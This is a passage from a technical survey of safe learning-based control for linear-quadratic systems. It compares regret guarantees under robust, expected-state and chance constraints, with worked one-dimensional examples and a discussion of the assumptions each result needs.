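The learner must also find an input that is safe for every system it still considers possible. With errors of up to 0.05 and limits of ±0.5, such an input exists only if the state is within 5 of zero. At larger states, the uncertainty about $a$ and $b$ makes the expected next state vary by more than the distance between the limits. As the error shrinks, the safe range widens in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. The largest state in $t$ steps of Gaussian noise grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so once the learner has a good enough estimate, it is very unlikely to reach a state with no safe input.

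### Noise that keeps reaching the limits

The $\sqrt{T}$ proof requires the learner to make corrections on a fixed share of steps. Schiffer and Janson (2024) guarantee this by assuming the noise has a fixed probability of carrying the state from an expected value at one limit past the point on the other side where corrections begin. In the example, that requires noise above $0.5 + 1.309 = 1.81$, which Gaussian noise exceeds on 3.5% of steps. Uniform noise between −1.73 and 1.73 never does, so the 2024 theorem does not cover it.

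In the 2025 proof, the state can take several steps to reach the region where corrections are necessary. Suppose the expected state is −0.5 and the noise is close to 1.73. The state is then about 1.23, just below 1.309, where corrections begin. The next expected state is about 0.47, so any noise above 0.84 takes the state past 1.309. Schiffer and Janson show that, at any step without a correction at the upper limit, the state has a fixed chance of rising by a fixed amount. It therefore reaches the correction region repeatedly, and the number of corrections grows in proportion to time.

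The estimation error is then of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, up to logarithmic factors. In a round of length $n$, planning for the wrong system and moving inputs to stay safe each add regret proportional to $n$ times this error. Each contribution is therefore of order $\sqrt{n}$. The last round is half the run, and the square roots of the round lengths add up to about $2.4\sqrt{T}$.

Two other parts are also of order $\sqrt{T}$. One comes from the warm-up, which lasts only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps and has a cost per step that is bounded up to logarithmic factors. The other comes from chance variation in the learner's realised cost.

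### Noise that rarely reaches the limits

When the noise is small compared with the limits, corrections are too rare to identify the system, but they also add little to the quadratic cost. Suppose again that the noise is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and let the limits be ±1.05. With a gain of 0.618, corrections begin at a state of 2.749. The learner can reach a state of at most $1.05 + 1.732 = 2.782$, which is only 0.033 higher. This gap is close to $T^{-1/4}$ when $T$ is a million steps.

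The controller needs a correction at the upper limit only when the state lands in this narrow strip. Since the expected state was at most 1.05, the noise must have been within 0.033 of its maximum, which happens on fewer than 1% of steps. The correction is also small, because the uncorrected controller would have taken the expected state at most $0.382 \times 0.033 = 0.013$ past the limit.

If the strip has width $g$, the probability of a correction is therefore at most proportional to $g$, and so is the size of the correction. With $g$ of order $T^{-1/4}$, the average cost per step is of order

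$$T^{-1/4} \times T^{-1/4} = T^{-1/2} ,$$

which adds up to $\sqrt{T}$ over the run. The warm-up leaves an estimation error of the same order, so the learner has to begin its corrections slightly early. This makes them somewhat more frequent and larger, but does not change the order.

The error in the gain also adds regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, as in unconstrained certainty equivalence. Truncation can't give the benchmark an advantage, because no controller has a lower long-run average cost than the unconstrained optimum.

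Both strategies therefore reach the same rate. In the small-noise case, the cost is flat near the unconstrained optimum, so the learner can tolerate a larger error. In the large-noise case, the cost is not flat, but the error shrinks faster. In the uniform example, with limits of ±0.5, the strip is 0.92 wide and the learner should use the truncated controller. With limits of ±1.1, the gain 0.618 never needs a correction.

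The constants in the large-noise case depend on the width of the strip, which the proof holds fixed as $T$ grows. A system near the boundary between the two cases, with a positive but tiny strip, might therefore need a very long run before the large-noise bound becomes useful.

### Other benchmarks

The 2024 paper doesn't restrict the benchmark to truncated linear controllers. It allows any family of rules with one adjustable parameter, as long as each rule depends only on the present state and the benchmark truncates it at the limits. One could, for example, start with a linear rule that aims for a point slightly away from a nearby wall. The family must meet two continuity conditions:

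- If a controller is the best one for slightly wrong values of $a$ and $b$, its average cost on the true system exceeds the best in the family by at most a multiple of the error.
- If two runs start from slightly different states and have the same noise, their total costs differ by at most a multiple of the initial difference, plus a term proportional to the error in $a$ and $b$.

The second condition lets the learner correct an input without considering the distant future. A correction shifts the next state a little, and the condition limits how much that shift can increase the control cost over all later steps.

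Under these conditions, the 2024 paper proves regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. This rate reflects the same trade-off between exploration and margins as in the algorithm of Li and colleagues, but the bound holds against stronger benchmarks and for unbounded noise. The learner explores for about $T^{2/3}$ steps, and the proof treats the order of its error as fixed after that. If the noise is large enough to guarantee frequent corrections, the regret improves to order $\sqrt{T}$.

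| Setting | Loss per step from an error $\nu$ | Size of the error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated linear benchmark, small noise | $\nu^2$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Truncated linear benchmark, large noise | $\nu$ | $t^{-1/2}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| General benchmark, any noise | $\nu$ | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

The small-noise argument doesn't carry over to general benchmarks. It relies on the cost of a linear controller being flat near its optimum and on the unconstrained optimum being linear. The two continuity conditions don't guarantee either property for other families of controllers, so the theorem has to allow for a loss proportional to the error.

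The 2024 paper does not prove that any family of controllers satisfies the conditions. In 2025, Schiffer and Janson proved both conditions for truncated linear controllers, in a proof that takes up much of the appendix. Under linear controllers, two runs with the same noise approach each other at a constant rate. Truncated controllers have kinks, and the learner places them using slightly wrong values of $a$ and $b$, so the distance between two runs can occasionally grow. The proof shows that this happens rarely enough that the runs still converge to each other.

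### What the theorem asks for

The rate holds only if the learner's initial knowledge meets demanding conditions. The safe warm-up controller must keep the expected next state inside the limits, with room for the coin flips, from every state that the noise is at all likely to produce. For Gaussian noise and a million steps, the papers' condition covers states up to about 10.7 in the example. A controller with gain 1 meets it only if $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 0.04. The initial estimate of their ratio must therefore be very precise, though their common size can still be quite uncertain. Schiffer and Janson argue that, for long runs, any safe learner needs almost as much initial knowledge.

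The warm-up also provides less information than its asymptotic rate suggests. With a linear starting controller and a million steps, each coin flip moves the input by only 0.07, so 1,000 flips leave a standard error of about 0.44 in $b$. The theorem's rate of $T^{-1/4}$ would give about 0.03. The difference comes from the logarithmic factors that the rate omits.

These factors are far larger elsewhere in the proof. The continuity result for truncated controllers assumes that the error in $a$ and $b$ is below $1/(\log T)^{46}$. An error of $T^{-1/4}$ is that small only once a run exceeds about $10^{574}$ steps. The theorem therefore establishes how regret grows in the limit but gives no usable bound for a run of practical length. The mechanism doesn't need such long runs, since in the example 2,500 steps of ordinary operation were enough to separate two systems that data from a linear controller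 could never distinguish.

No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ for every problem the theorem covers, because problems with very loose limits are practically unconstrained and the unconstrained lower bound applies to them. That argument doesn't rule out a better rate when the limits bind often and the learner gets its information by obeying them, without deliberate exploration.

The algorithms need to know $T$ in advance, and they limit only the state. A limit on the input could rule out the correction needed to keep the state safe. Schiffer and Janson expect that a learner could handle both kinds of limit by planning with slightly tighter limits, but they leave the proof to future work. They also leave open whether any learner can achieve even $T^{2/3}$ regret against the best of all safe controllers, and whether free exploration gives $\sqrt{T}$ regret for every kind of noise in more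 than one dimension.

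## How does optimism reach the best rate in many dimensions?

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, preprint, April 2026) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in any number of dimensions. Its learner uses ordinary linear controllers and gets its information through optimism rather than from corrections at the limits. The learner must satisfy chance constraints, which are weaker than the robust constraints of Li and colleagues.

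### A policy as a covariance

If a stable linear controller runs for a long time under Gaussian noise, the state and input settle into a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of that distribution determines both the average cost and how often the state exceeds a limit. In one dimension,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} s & c \\ c & v \end{pmatrix},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the state, $v$ the variance of the input and $c$ their covariance. In the example with $a = b = 1$ and noise of variance 1, the gain 0.618 gives $s = 1.171$, $v = 0.447$ and $c = -0.724$.

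In the long run, the next state must have the same variance as the current one, so $s = s + 2c + v + 1$, or $2c + v + 1 = 0$. The average cost is $s + v$. This constraint and the cost are both linear in the entries of $\Sigma$, whereas the cost was a ratio of two quadratics when written in terms of the gain. The only other condition is that $\Sigma$, as a covariance matrix, must be positive semidefinite, which here means that $s$ and $v$ cannot be negative and $sv \ge c^2$.

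In any dimension, the best controller for a known system therefore solves

$$\min_{\Sigma \succeq 0}\; \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma_{xx}) + \operatorname{tr}(R\Sigma_{uu}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Sigma_{xx} = [A\;\,B]\,\Sigma\,[A\;\,B]^\top + W ,$$

where $W$ is the covariance of the noise and the subscripts mark the blocks of $\Sigma$ for states and inputs. This is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem with a linear objective and linear constraints on a positive semidefinite matrix. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently.

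The solution also determines the learner's input, $u_t = -Kx_t + \eta_t$ with $K = -\Sigma_{ux}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$. The random term $\eta_t$ supplies the part of the variance $\Sigma_{uu}$ that $-Kx_t$ does not. For the best controller in the example, $K = 0.724/1.171 = 0.618$ and $\eta_t$ has zero variance.

The random input matters when the learner mixes two policies. The average of two valid covariance matrices is always valid, but usually only a controller that adds noise to its input can produce it. For example, averaging the matrices for gains of 0.5 and 1 gives the matrix for a gain of 0.714 with added input noise of variance 0.071.

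### A chance constraint as a limit on variance

Suppose the state must satisfy $P(x_t \le 1.7) \ge 0.95$. A Gaussian variable with mean zero stays below 1.645 standard deviations with probability 95%, so the constraint is equivalent to

$$s \le \left(\frac{1.7}{1.645}\right)^2 \approx 1.068 .$$

Under the unconstrained optimal controller, the state has variance 1.171 and stays below 1.7 on only 94.2% of steps. The best linear controller that satisfies the constraint has a gain of about 0.748 and an average cost of 1.665, which is 0.047 more than without the constraint.

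The same step works for any limit on a weighted sum of states and inputs. If the weights form a vector $\alpha$, the limit is $\ell$ and the permitted probability of a violation is $\delta < 0.5$, the constraint becomes

$$\alpha^\top \Sigma\,\alpha \le \left(\frac{\ell}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. This is linear in $\Sigma$, so the semidefinite programme can include it directly. A robust constraint doesn't fit in the same way, because the largest possible state is not a linear function of the covariance.

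The equivalence also depends on the Gaussian distribution. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest handling other noise with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large value from the variance alone. But that bound must hold for every distribution with a given variance, so in the example it would require a state variance of at most $1.7^2/19 = 0.152$, while the noise alone contributes 1. No linear controller could meet this requirement unless the limit were at least 4.36.

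### Optimism as weaker noise

Cohen, Koren and Mansour used this covariance description for LQR without constraints in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (2019). It gave them the first computationally efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Their learner doesn't know $A$ and $B$, so it replaces the steady-state condition with a looser one:

$$\Sigma_{xx} \succeq [\hat A\;\,\hat B]\,\Sigma\,[\hat A\;\,\hat B]^\top + W - h\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma)\,I .$$

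Here $V$ is the data matrix from the confidence set, and $h$ is a coefficient the learner fixes in advance. The last term has the same effect as weaker noise, and it is large for policies that move the state and input in directions the data hardly cover. With high probability, every steady-state covariance of the true system satisfies the looser condition. The lowest cost in the programme is then at most the true optimum, and the learner doesn't have to search over possible systems.

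The term is linear in $\Sigma$, which keeps the programme simple, but $h$ has to grow like $\sqrt{T}$ for the term to be a valid bound. After $t$ steps of ordinary data, the real error is about $1/\sqrt{t}$, while the linear bound is about $\sqrt{T}/t$, ignoring constants. The two agree at the end of the run. In a run of a million steps, the linear bound is ten times too large at step 10,000, and before about step 1,000 it is too loose to be useful. Summed over the whole run, the bound is larger than the real error by only a logarithmic factor.

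Hutchinson and colleagues add the chance constraints to this programme. Suppose the estimates in the example are correct, but the learner's uncertainty makes it plan with a noise variance of 0.99 instead of 1. Under the limit $s \le 1.068$, it would choose a gain of 0.729 and predict a cost of 1.637, less than the achievable 1.665. On the true system, this gain produces a state variance of 1.079 and keeps the state below 1.7 on only 94.9% of steps, so the learner can't use it unchanged.

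### The safe version

The complete algorithm assumes a known linear controller that stabilizes the system and satisfies every constraint with some slack. It works as follows:

1. For a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, run the safe controller with small random inputs, and use the data for a first estimate of $A$ and $B$.
2. Whenever the determinant of $V$ has doubled, estimate $A$ and $B$ again by least squares, leaving out the most recent $\rho$ steps.
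3. Solve the optimistic programme with the chance constraints. Call the solution $\Sigma^{\text{o}}$.
4. Compute the covariance $\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ that the safe controller would have if the estimates were correct.
5. Find the largest $\varphi \le 1$ for which $\varphi\Sigma^{\text{o}} + (1-\varphi)\Sigma^{\text{safe}}$ meets every variance limit with a margin of $h'\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma)$, where $h'$ is a larger multiple of $h$.
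6. At every step, move the target covariance a small fraction of the way towards this mixture, and apply the gain and input noise that the target specifies.

The pessimistic set consists of the matrices that meet the limits with the margin included. Step 5 scales back covariance matrices in the same way that ROFUL, the bandit algorithm by Hutchinson and colleagues, scales back actions.

In the example, the gain 0.9 can serve as the safe controller. Its state variance is 1.010 and its cost is 1.828. The variance is only 0.058 below the limit, but no linear controller can be more than 0.068 below it because the noise alone contributes a variance of 1.

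Suppose the margin in step 5 is 0.022. The target variance can then be at most 1.046, so the learner can go 62% of the way from the safe policy to the optimistic one. The remaining 38% is the margin divided by the slack, $0.022/0.058$. The resulting mixture has a gain of 0.79 and input noise of variance 0.007. On the true system, it costs 1.720 per step and keeps the state below 1.7 with probability 95.1%.

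If the learner knew the system, it could use a policy with the same margin and a lower cost, 1.699. However, the mixture's covariance always contains 62% of the optimistic covariance, so the learner keeps collecting data in the directions where the optimistic prediction could be wrong.

### Why the margin can shrink fast enough

The learner loses an amount proportional to its margin at every step, as in the algorithm of Li and colleagues. But the margin in their algorithm depends on the size of the whole confidence set, which only deliberate exploration can shrink.

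The margin in step 5 depends only on $\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma)$, the uncertainty about the policy the learner plans to use. Running that policy reduces this uncertainty. For example, a learner that applies the gain 0.748 for 10,000 steps can't estimate $a$ and $b$ separately, but it can estimate the closed-loop factor to within about 0.01, and therefore the state variance under this gain to within about 0.006. It can then check that the gain is safe without identifying $b$.

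This alone would not stop the learner from settling on a poor policy known to be safe. The looser steady-state condition prevents that by favouring policies the learner has not yet tested. If such a policy might cost less, the learner mixes it in and learns whether it does.

As the learner repeatedly uses policies, the data it collects make $\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma)$ fall roughly like $1/t$ in each direction, so the sum over a million steps is about 14 per direction. The proof shows that this sum grows only logarithmically even though the policy changes. Multiplying it by $h$ or $h'$, both of order $\sqrt{T}$, gives a total loss of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

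Whether certainty equivalence could also reach this rate under constraints is an open question that Hutchinson and colleagues leave for later work.

### The covariance at every step

Without constraints, only the total cost matters, so Cohen, Koren and Mansour could let the actual covariance differ from the target at some steps as long as the total difference stayed small. A chance constraint doesn't allow this because it must hold at every step. Suppose the state's variance were 1.02 on nine steps out of ten and 1.5 on the tenth. The average would be 1.068, which is the limit, but on every tenth step the state would have only a 91.7% chance of staying below 1.7.

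The proof therefore has to bound the actual covariance at each step, and two features of the algorithm help. One is the delay in step 2. If the learner used every measurement immediately, a large disturbance could change both the state and the gain. Their product would not be Gaussian, and a limit on the variance would no longer guarantee the stated probability.

Because of the delay, the gains used in the last $\rho$ steps depend only on data from before those steps. Given those data, the present state and input are exactly Gaussian, and their mean is nearly zero because the effect of the earlier state fades quickly. So $\rho$ only has to grow like $\log T$, as does the policy memory of Li and colleagues.

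The other feature is the gradual change in step 6, which avoids unsafe switches between safe controllers. At each step, the learner moves the target by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is roughly 0.1% in a run of a million steps.

Li and colleagues also change policy slowly, but they need an intermediate policy because their set of verified policies changes whenever the estimate changes. The pessimistic set here doesn't depend on the estimate of $A$ and $B$. Its margin depends only on $V$, which new data can only make larger, so the set never loses a policy. The set is also convex, so the learner can move in a straight line from any earlier target to the new mixture.

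Together, these features keep the excess of the actual covariance over the target to at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{T}\,\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1}\Sigma) .$$

The first term comes mainly from the target's movement. The learner covers it by tightening every variance limit by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. The second term comes from errors in the estimated system, which the margin in step 5 covers.

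Earlier proofs for optimistic control work with the Riccati matrix $P$, which measures future cost. Working with the covariance instead has the added benefit that neither cost matrix has to be positive definite, whereas Cohen, Koren and Mansour require both to be.

### Four parts of the regret

Let $\tilde J$ be the lowest average cost that the true system allows under the slightly tightened limits. The regret then splits into four parts:

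| Part | Difference |
|---|---|
| I | actual cost minus the cost that the target predicts |
| II | predicted cost of the target minus $\tilde J$ |
| III | $\tilde J$ over the run minus the benchmark's expected cost |
| IV | cost of the initial phase minus $\tilde J$ over those steps |

Part I includes chance variation in the realised cost, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$ even when the actual covariance matches the target exactly. The rest of Part I comes from the gap between the two covariances, which is small enough on average that it also adds only order $\sqrt{T}$.

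Part II depends on how far the target is from the best covariance. After each update, the target takes on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps to approach the new mixture, but there are only about $\log T$ updates. The difference between the mixture and the optimistic policy adds regret in proportion to $1-\varphi$, which is at most the margin divided by the slack. Less slack therefore makes the regret bound larger here too. The optimistic policy adds no regret, because its predicted cost is at most $\tilde J$.

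Part III comes from the tightened limits. In the example, lowering the variance limit by 0.001 raises the best achievable cost by about 0.0012 per step, or 1,200 over a million steps. A reduction of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ therefore adds regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Part IV is also of order $\sqrt{T}$ because the initial phase lasts on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps.

These orders omit very large constants. With the safe gain of 0.9, random inputs can be at most 0.042, so the estimate of $b$ would still have a standard error of about 0.75 after 1,000 steps of the initial phase. The proof makes this phase much longer than $\sqrt{T}$ steps and requires $T$ to exceed a threshold. With the proof's constants, the initial phase in this example would be longer than the whole run unless $T$ were greater than $10^{50}$. The paper reports no experiments, so how the algorithm behaves on runs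 of practical length is unknown. The learner must also know $T$ in advance, since most of its settings depend on $T$.

### What a 5% chance constraint permits

For a long enough run, the theorem guarantees that every chance constraint holds at every step, including during the initial phase. It also guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta/T$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension and with $\log T$.

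The benchmark is linear, so it can meet the limit in the example only by reducing the variance of the state in both directions. A controller that keeps the gain 0.618 but aims for −0.08 instead of zero also stays below 1.7 with probability 95%. Its cost is 1.624 per step, compared with 1.665 for the best linear controller. A learner that exactly matched the linear benchmark would therefore have regret against this controller that grows in proportion to time, reaching about 40,000 after a million steps.

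The safety guarantee is also limited. A 5% chance constraint permits up to 500 violations on average in 10,000 steps, and a system with an upper and a lower limit may violate each one up to 500 times on average. This allowance also applies after the learning period. The constraint binds at the gain 0.748, so even the benchmark has about 500 violations.

The constraint also does not limit the risk from each individual state. If the state is at 1.7 and the gain is 0.748, the next state has about a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, twice the permitted average. Violations therefore tend to occur close together. Schiffer and Janson's expected-state constraint is stricter in this respect because it applies separately to every state the system reaches.

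Staying safe over a whole trajectory is a much stronger requirement than limiting the risk at each step. If violations at different steps were independent, a controller with a 5% risk per step would have a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Correlation between steps raises this chance somewhat, but over 10,000 steps a violation is practically certain.

Limiting the risk at each step to 0.0005% is enough to keep the total risk over 10,000 steps below 5%. This requires the state's mean to be at least 4.42 standard deviations below the limit. No linear controller in the example can do this with a limit of 1.7, because the standard deviation is always at least 1. With a limit of 4.8, even the unconstrained optimum would meet this requirement.

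For longer runs, the permitted risk per step has to shrink in proportion to $1/T$. The theorem's constants may grow polynomially with $1/\delta$, so the theorem as stated does not guarantee regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in that case. In the detailed constants, the terms that grow like $1/\delta$ also contain a factor of $\delta/T$, which cancels that growth. The real dependence on $\delta$ may therefore be only logarithmic, but Hutchinson and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for whole trajectories.

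## Which assumptions carry the guarantees in linear systems?

The guarantees for constrained LQR depend on assumptions about the system and what the learner knows at the start. Some only simplify a proof, while others are necessary for any safe learner. The table compares the results. In it, "light-tailed" means that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

| Result | Constraint | Noise | Dimension | Benchmark | Starting knowledge | Regret |
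|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | robust | bounded | any | best safe linear controller | estimates of $A$ and $B$ with error bounds | no bound (offline) |
| Li and colleagues | robust | bounded | any | best safe linear controller | small set of systems, one gain that stabilizes them all, slack | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | expected-state | light-tailed, large | one | truncated controllers of a general family | bounded set of systems, safe controller with slack | $\sqrt{T}$ |
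| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | expected-state | light-tailed | one | truncated controllers of a general family | the same | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | expected-state | light-tailed | one | best truncated linear controller | the same | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | chance | Gaussian | any | best linear controller under the same constraints | safe controller with slack, bound on the size of $A$ and $B$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

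In every row, the learner also sees the whole state and knows the cost, the limits, and either the noise distribution or a bound on the noise.

### A safe controller with slack

Slack gives the learner room to run its first experiments. Later, it guarantees the intermediate policies in Li and colleagues' method and limits how far Hutchinson and colleagues' learner has to scale back.

The chance constraint from the previous section limits the variance of the state to 1.068. The gains 0.748 and 1.252 both reach this limit, with closed-loop factors of 0.252 and −0.252 and average costs of 1.665 and 2.743, respectively. Suppose the learner knows only that the gain 1.252 is safe and that the true system is either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1.504, -1)$. Both systems have the factor −0.252 under this gain, so the learner cannot tell them apart from the data. A higher gain would break the limit in the first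 system, a lower gain would break it in the second, and independent noise added to the input would break it in both. A learner that can only change the gain or add such noise therefore has to keep the gain 1.252, and if the true system is $(1, 1)$, its regret grows by about 1.08 per step.

Even a little slack resolves this. If the known safe gain is 1.2, the variance is 1.042, which leaves room for input noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. After about 160 steps, the standard error in $b$ is 0.5, so the values 1 and −1 are four standard errors apart. With a slack of 0.0001 in the variance, the same accuracy takes about 43,000 steps. The time needed is inversely proportional to the slack, so the learner gets stuck permanently only when the slack is zero.

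Having little slack does less harm when the safe controller is already good. The gain 0.78 has a slack of only 0.017, but its average cost is only 0.025 above that of the best safe linear controller. If the learner needs a margin of 0.022, it has to wait until more data reduce that margin, but it loses little in the meantime. The theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues doesn't distinguish this case from one where the safe controller is poor. Its regret bound and the shortest run it covers both grow polynomially in the inverse of the slack. The theorem gives only an upper bound on regret, so it doesn't establish how much of this growth is necessary.

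### How much the learner must know at the start

A learner that knows nothing about the system cannot guarantee safety past the first step, so some starting knowledge is essential to the result and not just to the proof. It can take the form of a small initial set of possible systems. How small the set must be depends on the limits and the noise. For bounded noise, Schiffer and Janson show that a linear controller can serve as the safe starting controller if $a$ and $b$ lie in known intervals no wider than

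$$\frac{\min(D_U, |D_L|) - \bar b/\log T}{(1 + \bar a/\underline b)\,(D_{\max} + \bar w)} .$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the largest possible parameters, $\underline b$ is the smallest possible $b$, $D_{\max}$ is the size of the larger limit, and $\bar w$ bounds the noise. With limits of ±1, uniform noise between −1.73 and 1.73, a million steps, and intervals centred on 1, the condition allows a width of 0.156. For the gain 1, a direct calculation allows about 0.33, so the formula is roughly twice as strict as necessary in this case.

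Hutchinson and colleagues do not assume that the initial set of possible systems is small. Their learner needs only a bound on the size of $A$ and $B$ and a controller known to be safe. If the gain 0.9 is known to satisfy the variance limit, $a - 0.9b$ must lie between −0.252 and 0.252, but $b$ can still vary widely. For example, $(a, b)$ could be $(1, 1)$ or $(3, 3.2)$. A learner can therefore start with poor parameter estimates if it has a controller known to be safe.

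Schiffer and Janson compare their assumption with feasibility, the minimum that any safe learner needs. A set of systems is feasible if some controller, possibly one that learns, stays safe with high probability whichever system in the set is the true one. Their theorems assume a known safe controller with enough margin to stay safe when the warm-up adds perturbations chosen by coin flips. As the number of steps $T$ grows, these perturbations shrink slowly, from 0.07 for a million steps to 0.036 for a trillion, so the assumption slowly approaches feasibility plus knowledge of a controller that achieves it.

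They also assume known positive lower bounds on $a$ and $b$, but only for convenience. The learner could do without these bounds by first exploring with its safe controller for $\log^{10} T$ steps, though this is shorter than the full run only if $T$ exceeds about $3 \times 10^{15}$.

All these learners control a system in one continuous run. Ahmadi and co-authors study safe learning as its own problem in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020) and *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023). Short runs with restarts can reduce how much a learner must know beforehand. Suppose a system without noise or input follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t$, the learner knows that $a$ lies between −2 and 2, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. A single step from a starting state of 0.5 is safe for every possible $a$ and reveals $a$ exactly. A run of ten steps would be safe for every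 possible $a$ only if it started within 0.001 of zero.

### Learning without a stabilizing controller

Most regret bounds for LQR assume that the learner starts with a controller that stabilizes the system. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020), Chen and Hazan prove that without such a controller, any learner, even a randomized one, has some system on which its loss is, with high probability, exponential in the dimension. This holds even when there is no noise. A fixed linear controller achieves constant regret on the systems in the proof, so they would be easy to control if they were known.

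For example, suppose $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + u_t$ in 20 dimensions, where $A$ doubles the length of every state and turns it in an unknown way. At each step the learner finds out what $A$ does to one new direction, and it can cancel only the part of the state that lies in directions it has already tried. The state therefore keeps nearly doubling until the learner has tried almost all of them. If every way of turning the state is equally likely, the state typically grows to more than 100,000 times its initial length before the learner can bring it back to zero.

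This loss doesn't grow with $T$, so regret can still be of order $\sqrt{T}$ on a fixed system. But a state that grows this much would violate almost any safety limit, so without the stabilizing controller, a safe learner's guarantee would be false, not just unproven.

In Chen and Hazan's systems, the controller can cancel the whole state at once. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, study systems with fewer inputs than states, where an input may take several steps to affect some of the states. For some classes of such systems, both the data needed to find a stabilizing controller and the regret of online LQR grow exponentially with the dimension. Earlier bounds that appeared polynomial can also grow exponentially, because they contain other system-dependent quantities that can be exponential in the dimension.

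Under further assumptions that keep the systems from being close to uncontrollable, Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the difficulty is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is roughly the number of steps the inputs need to influence every state. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) uses the same index to classify systems by how much data is needed to estimate their parameters. It leaves open whether the data needed for a chain of integrators, such as position, velocity and acceleration, grow only polynomially with the length of the chain.

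An estimate that is accurate in the usual sense may not be enough to stabilize a system. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) presents a class of systems that are easy to identify, because the noise excites every mode, but still require exponentially many samples to stabilize.

A chain of ten states shows how this can happen. At each step, the first state grows by 10% and gains half of the second state. Each of the next eight states becomes half of the state after it, the tenth becomes the input, and every state receives noise of variance 1. The input is halved nine times before it reaches the first state, so the stabilizing controller that uses the least input has to multiply the first state by about 230.

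With a gain this large, a tiny estimation error can keep the controller from stabilizing the system. For example, the controller fails if the input also directly affects the first state with coefficient −0.0004 and the learner has estimated that coefficient as zero. With inputs of variance 1, estimating the coefficient to within 0.0004 takes about six million steps, while the first state grows by a factor of almost 14,000 every 100 steps. Each further state in the chain multiplies the number of steps needed for the estimate by almost five.

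### Noise in every direction

Hutchinson and colleagues assume that the noise has a positive variance in every direction. Their algorithm limits the variance of the state and input but doesn't check stability separately, so the proof has to derive stability from that limit. In one dimension with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the long-run variance $s$ of the state and the closed-loop factor $f$ satisfy

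$$s = f^2 s + \sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{s} .$$

An upper limit on $s$ therefore keeps $f$ below 1 in size. In the example, the limit of 1.068 keeps it below 0.252.

The argument fails in a direction that the noise never reaches. Suppose a second state grows by 50% per step, has its own input, starts at zero and receives no noise. Its variance is zero if the controller ignores it, so the optimization can leave it uncontrolled. Any small disturbance would then grow without limit. Here the learner could add noise through the second input, so the result may still hold even though the proof fails. If there are few inputs and many states, such noise may take too long to reach states far from the inputs. According to *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, the noise misses some directions in the hard systems of Tsiamis and colleagues, which are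 hard to stabilize because they are hard to identify.

Li and colleagues bound the estimation error by assuming that the noise exceeds a fixed size in every direction with at least a fixed probability. Their learner clips its estimates of past disturbances, which can make its controller nonlinear, so estimation bounds for linear controllers don't apply.

Schiffer and Janson also need the noise to have a bounded density, which rules out noise that takes only a few values. Their learner gets its information from steps where the input is corrected. These steps occur only after particular values of the noise, so the proof must show that the state still varies among them. If the density never exceeds $B$, the variance of the noise given any event of probability $p$ is at least $p^2/(16B^2)$. For Gaussian noise and an event that occurs on 21% of steps, this bound is 0.017. This part of the proof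 would fail for noise that takes only two values, though the learner might still identify the system by combining corrected and ordinary steps.

### Seeing the state and knowing the limits

Every learner in the table uses the exact state both to estimate the system and to choose a safe input. Suppose a learner knows that $a = b = 1$ but measures the state with a fresh error of up to 0.1 at each step. To guarantee that the expected next state stays between −0.5 and 0.5, it has to aim for a value between −0.4 and 0.4. More data would not remove this margin, so its regret against a benchmark that sees the exact state would grow in proportion to $T$. Under partial observation, a fairer benchmark would have the same measurements and need a similar margin. Liu's results show that, even without constraints, the regret rate under partial observation depends on which parts of the state enter the cost.

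Not knowing the cost function would matter less if the learner could observe the cost after each step. Under a fixed gain $K$, the observed costs determine only $q + K^2 r$, where $q$ and $r$ are the weights on the squared state and input. To separate $q$ from $r$, the learner has to vary the ratio of input to state, as it does to separate $a$ from $b$. If it observes the cost without error, a single deviation from the fixed gain is enough.

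Knowledge of the noise matters more for safety. Hutchinson and colleagues use the known noise covariance to compute a policy. If the true noise variance in the example is 1.1 instead of 1, the gain 0.748 breaks the limit on 5.8% of steps instead of 5%. The learner could estimate the variance from its prediction errors, with a standard error of about 0.014 after 10,000 steps. The extra margin for this error would fall like $1/\sqrt{t}$ and add regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The assumption of known noise therefore probably simplifies the proof but is not needed for the result.

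The learner may, however, have no safe way to find the safety limits. If it can detect a limit only by violating it, it has to stay in the region it already knows to be safe, and better estimates of $A$ and $B$ cannot extend that region.

### When recovery takes several steps

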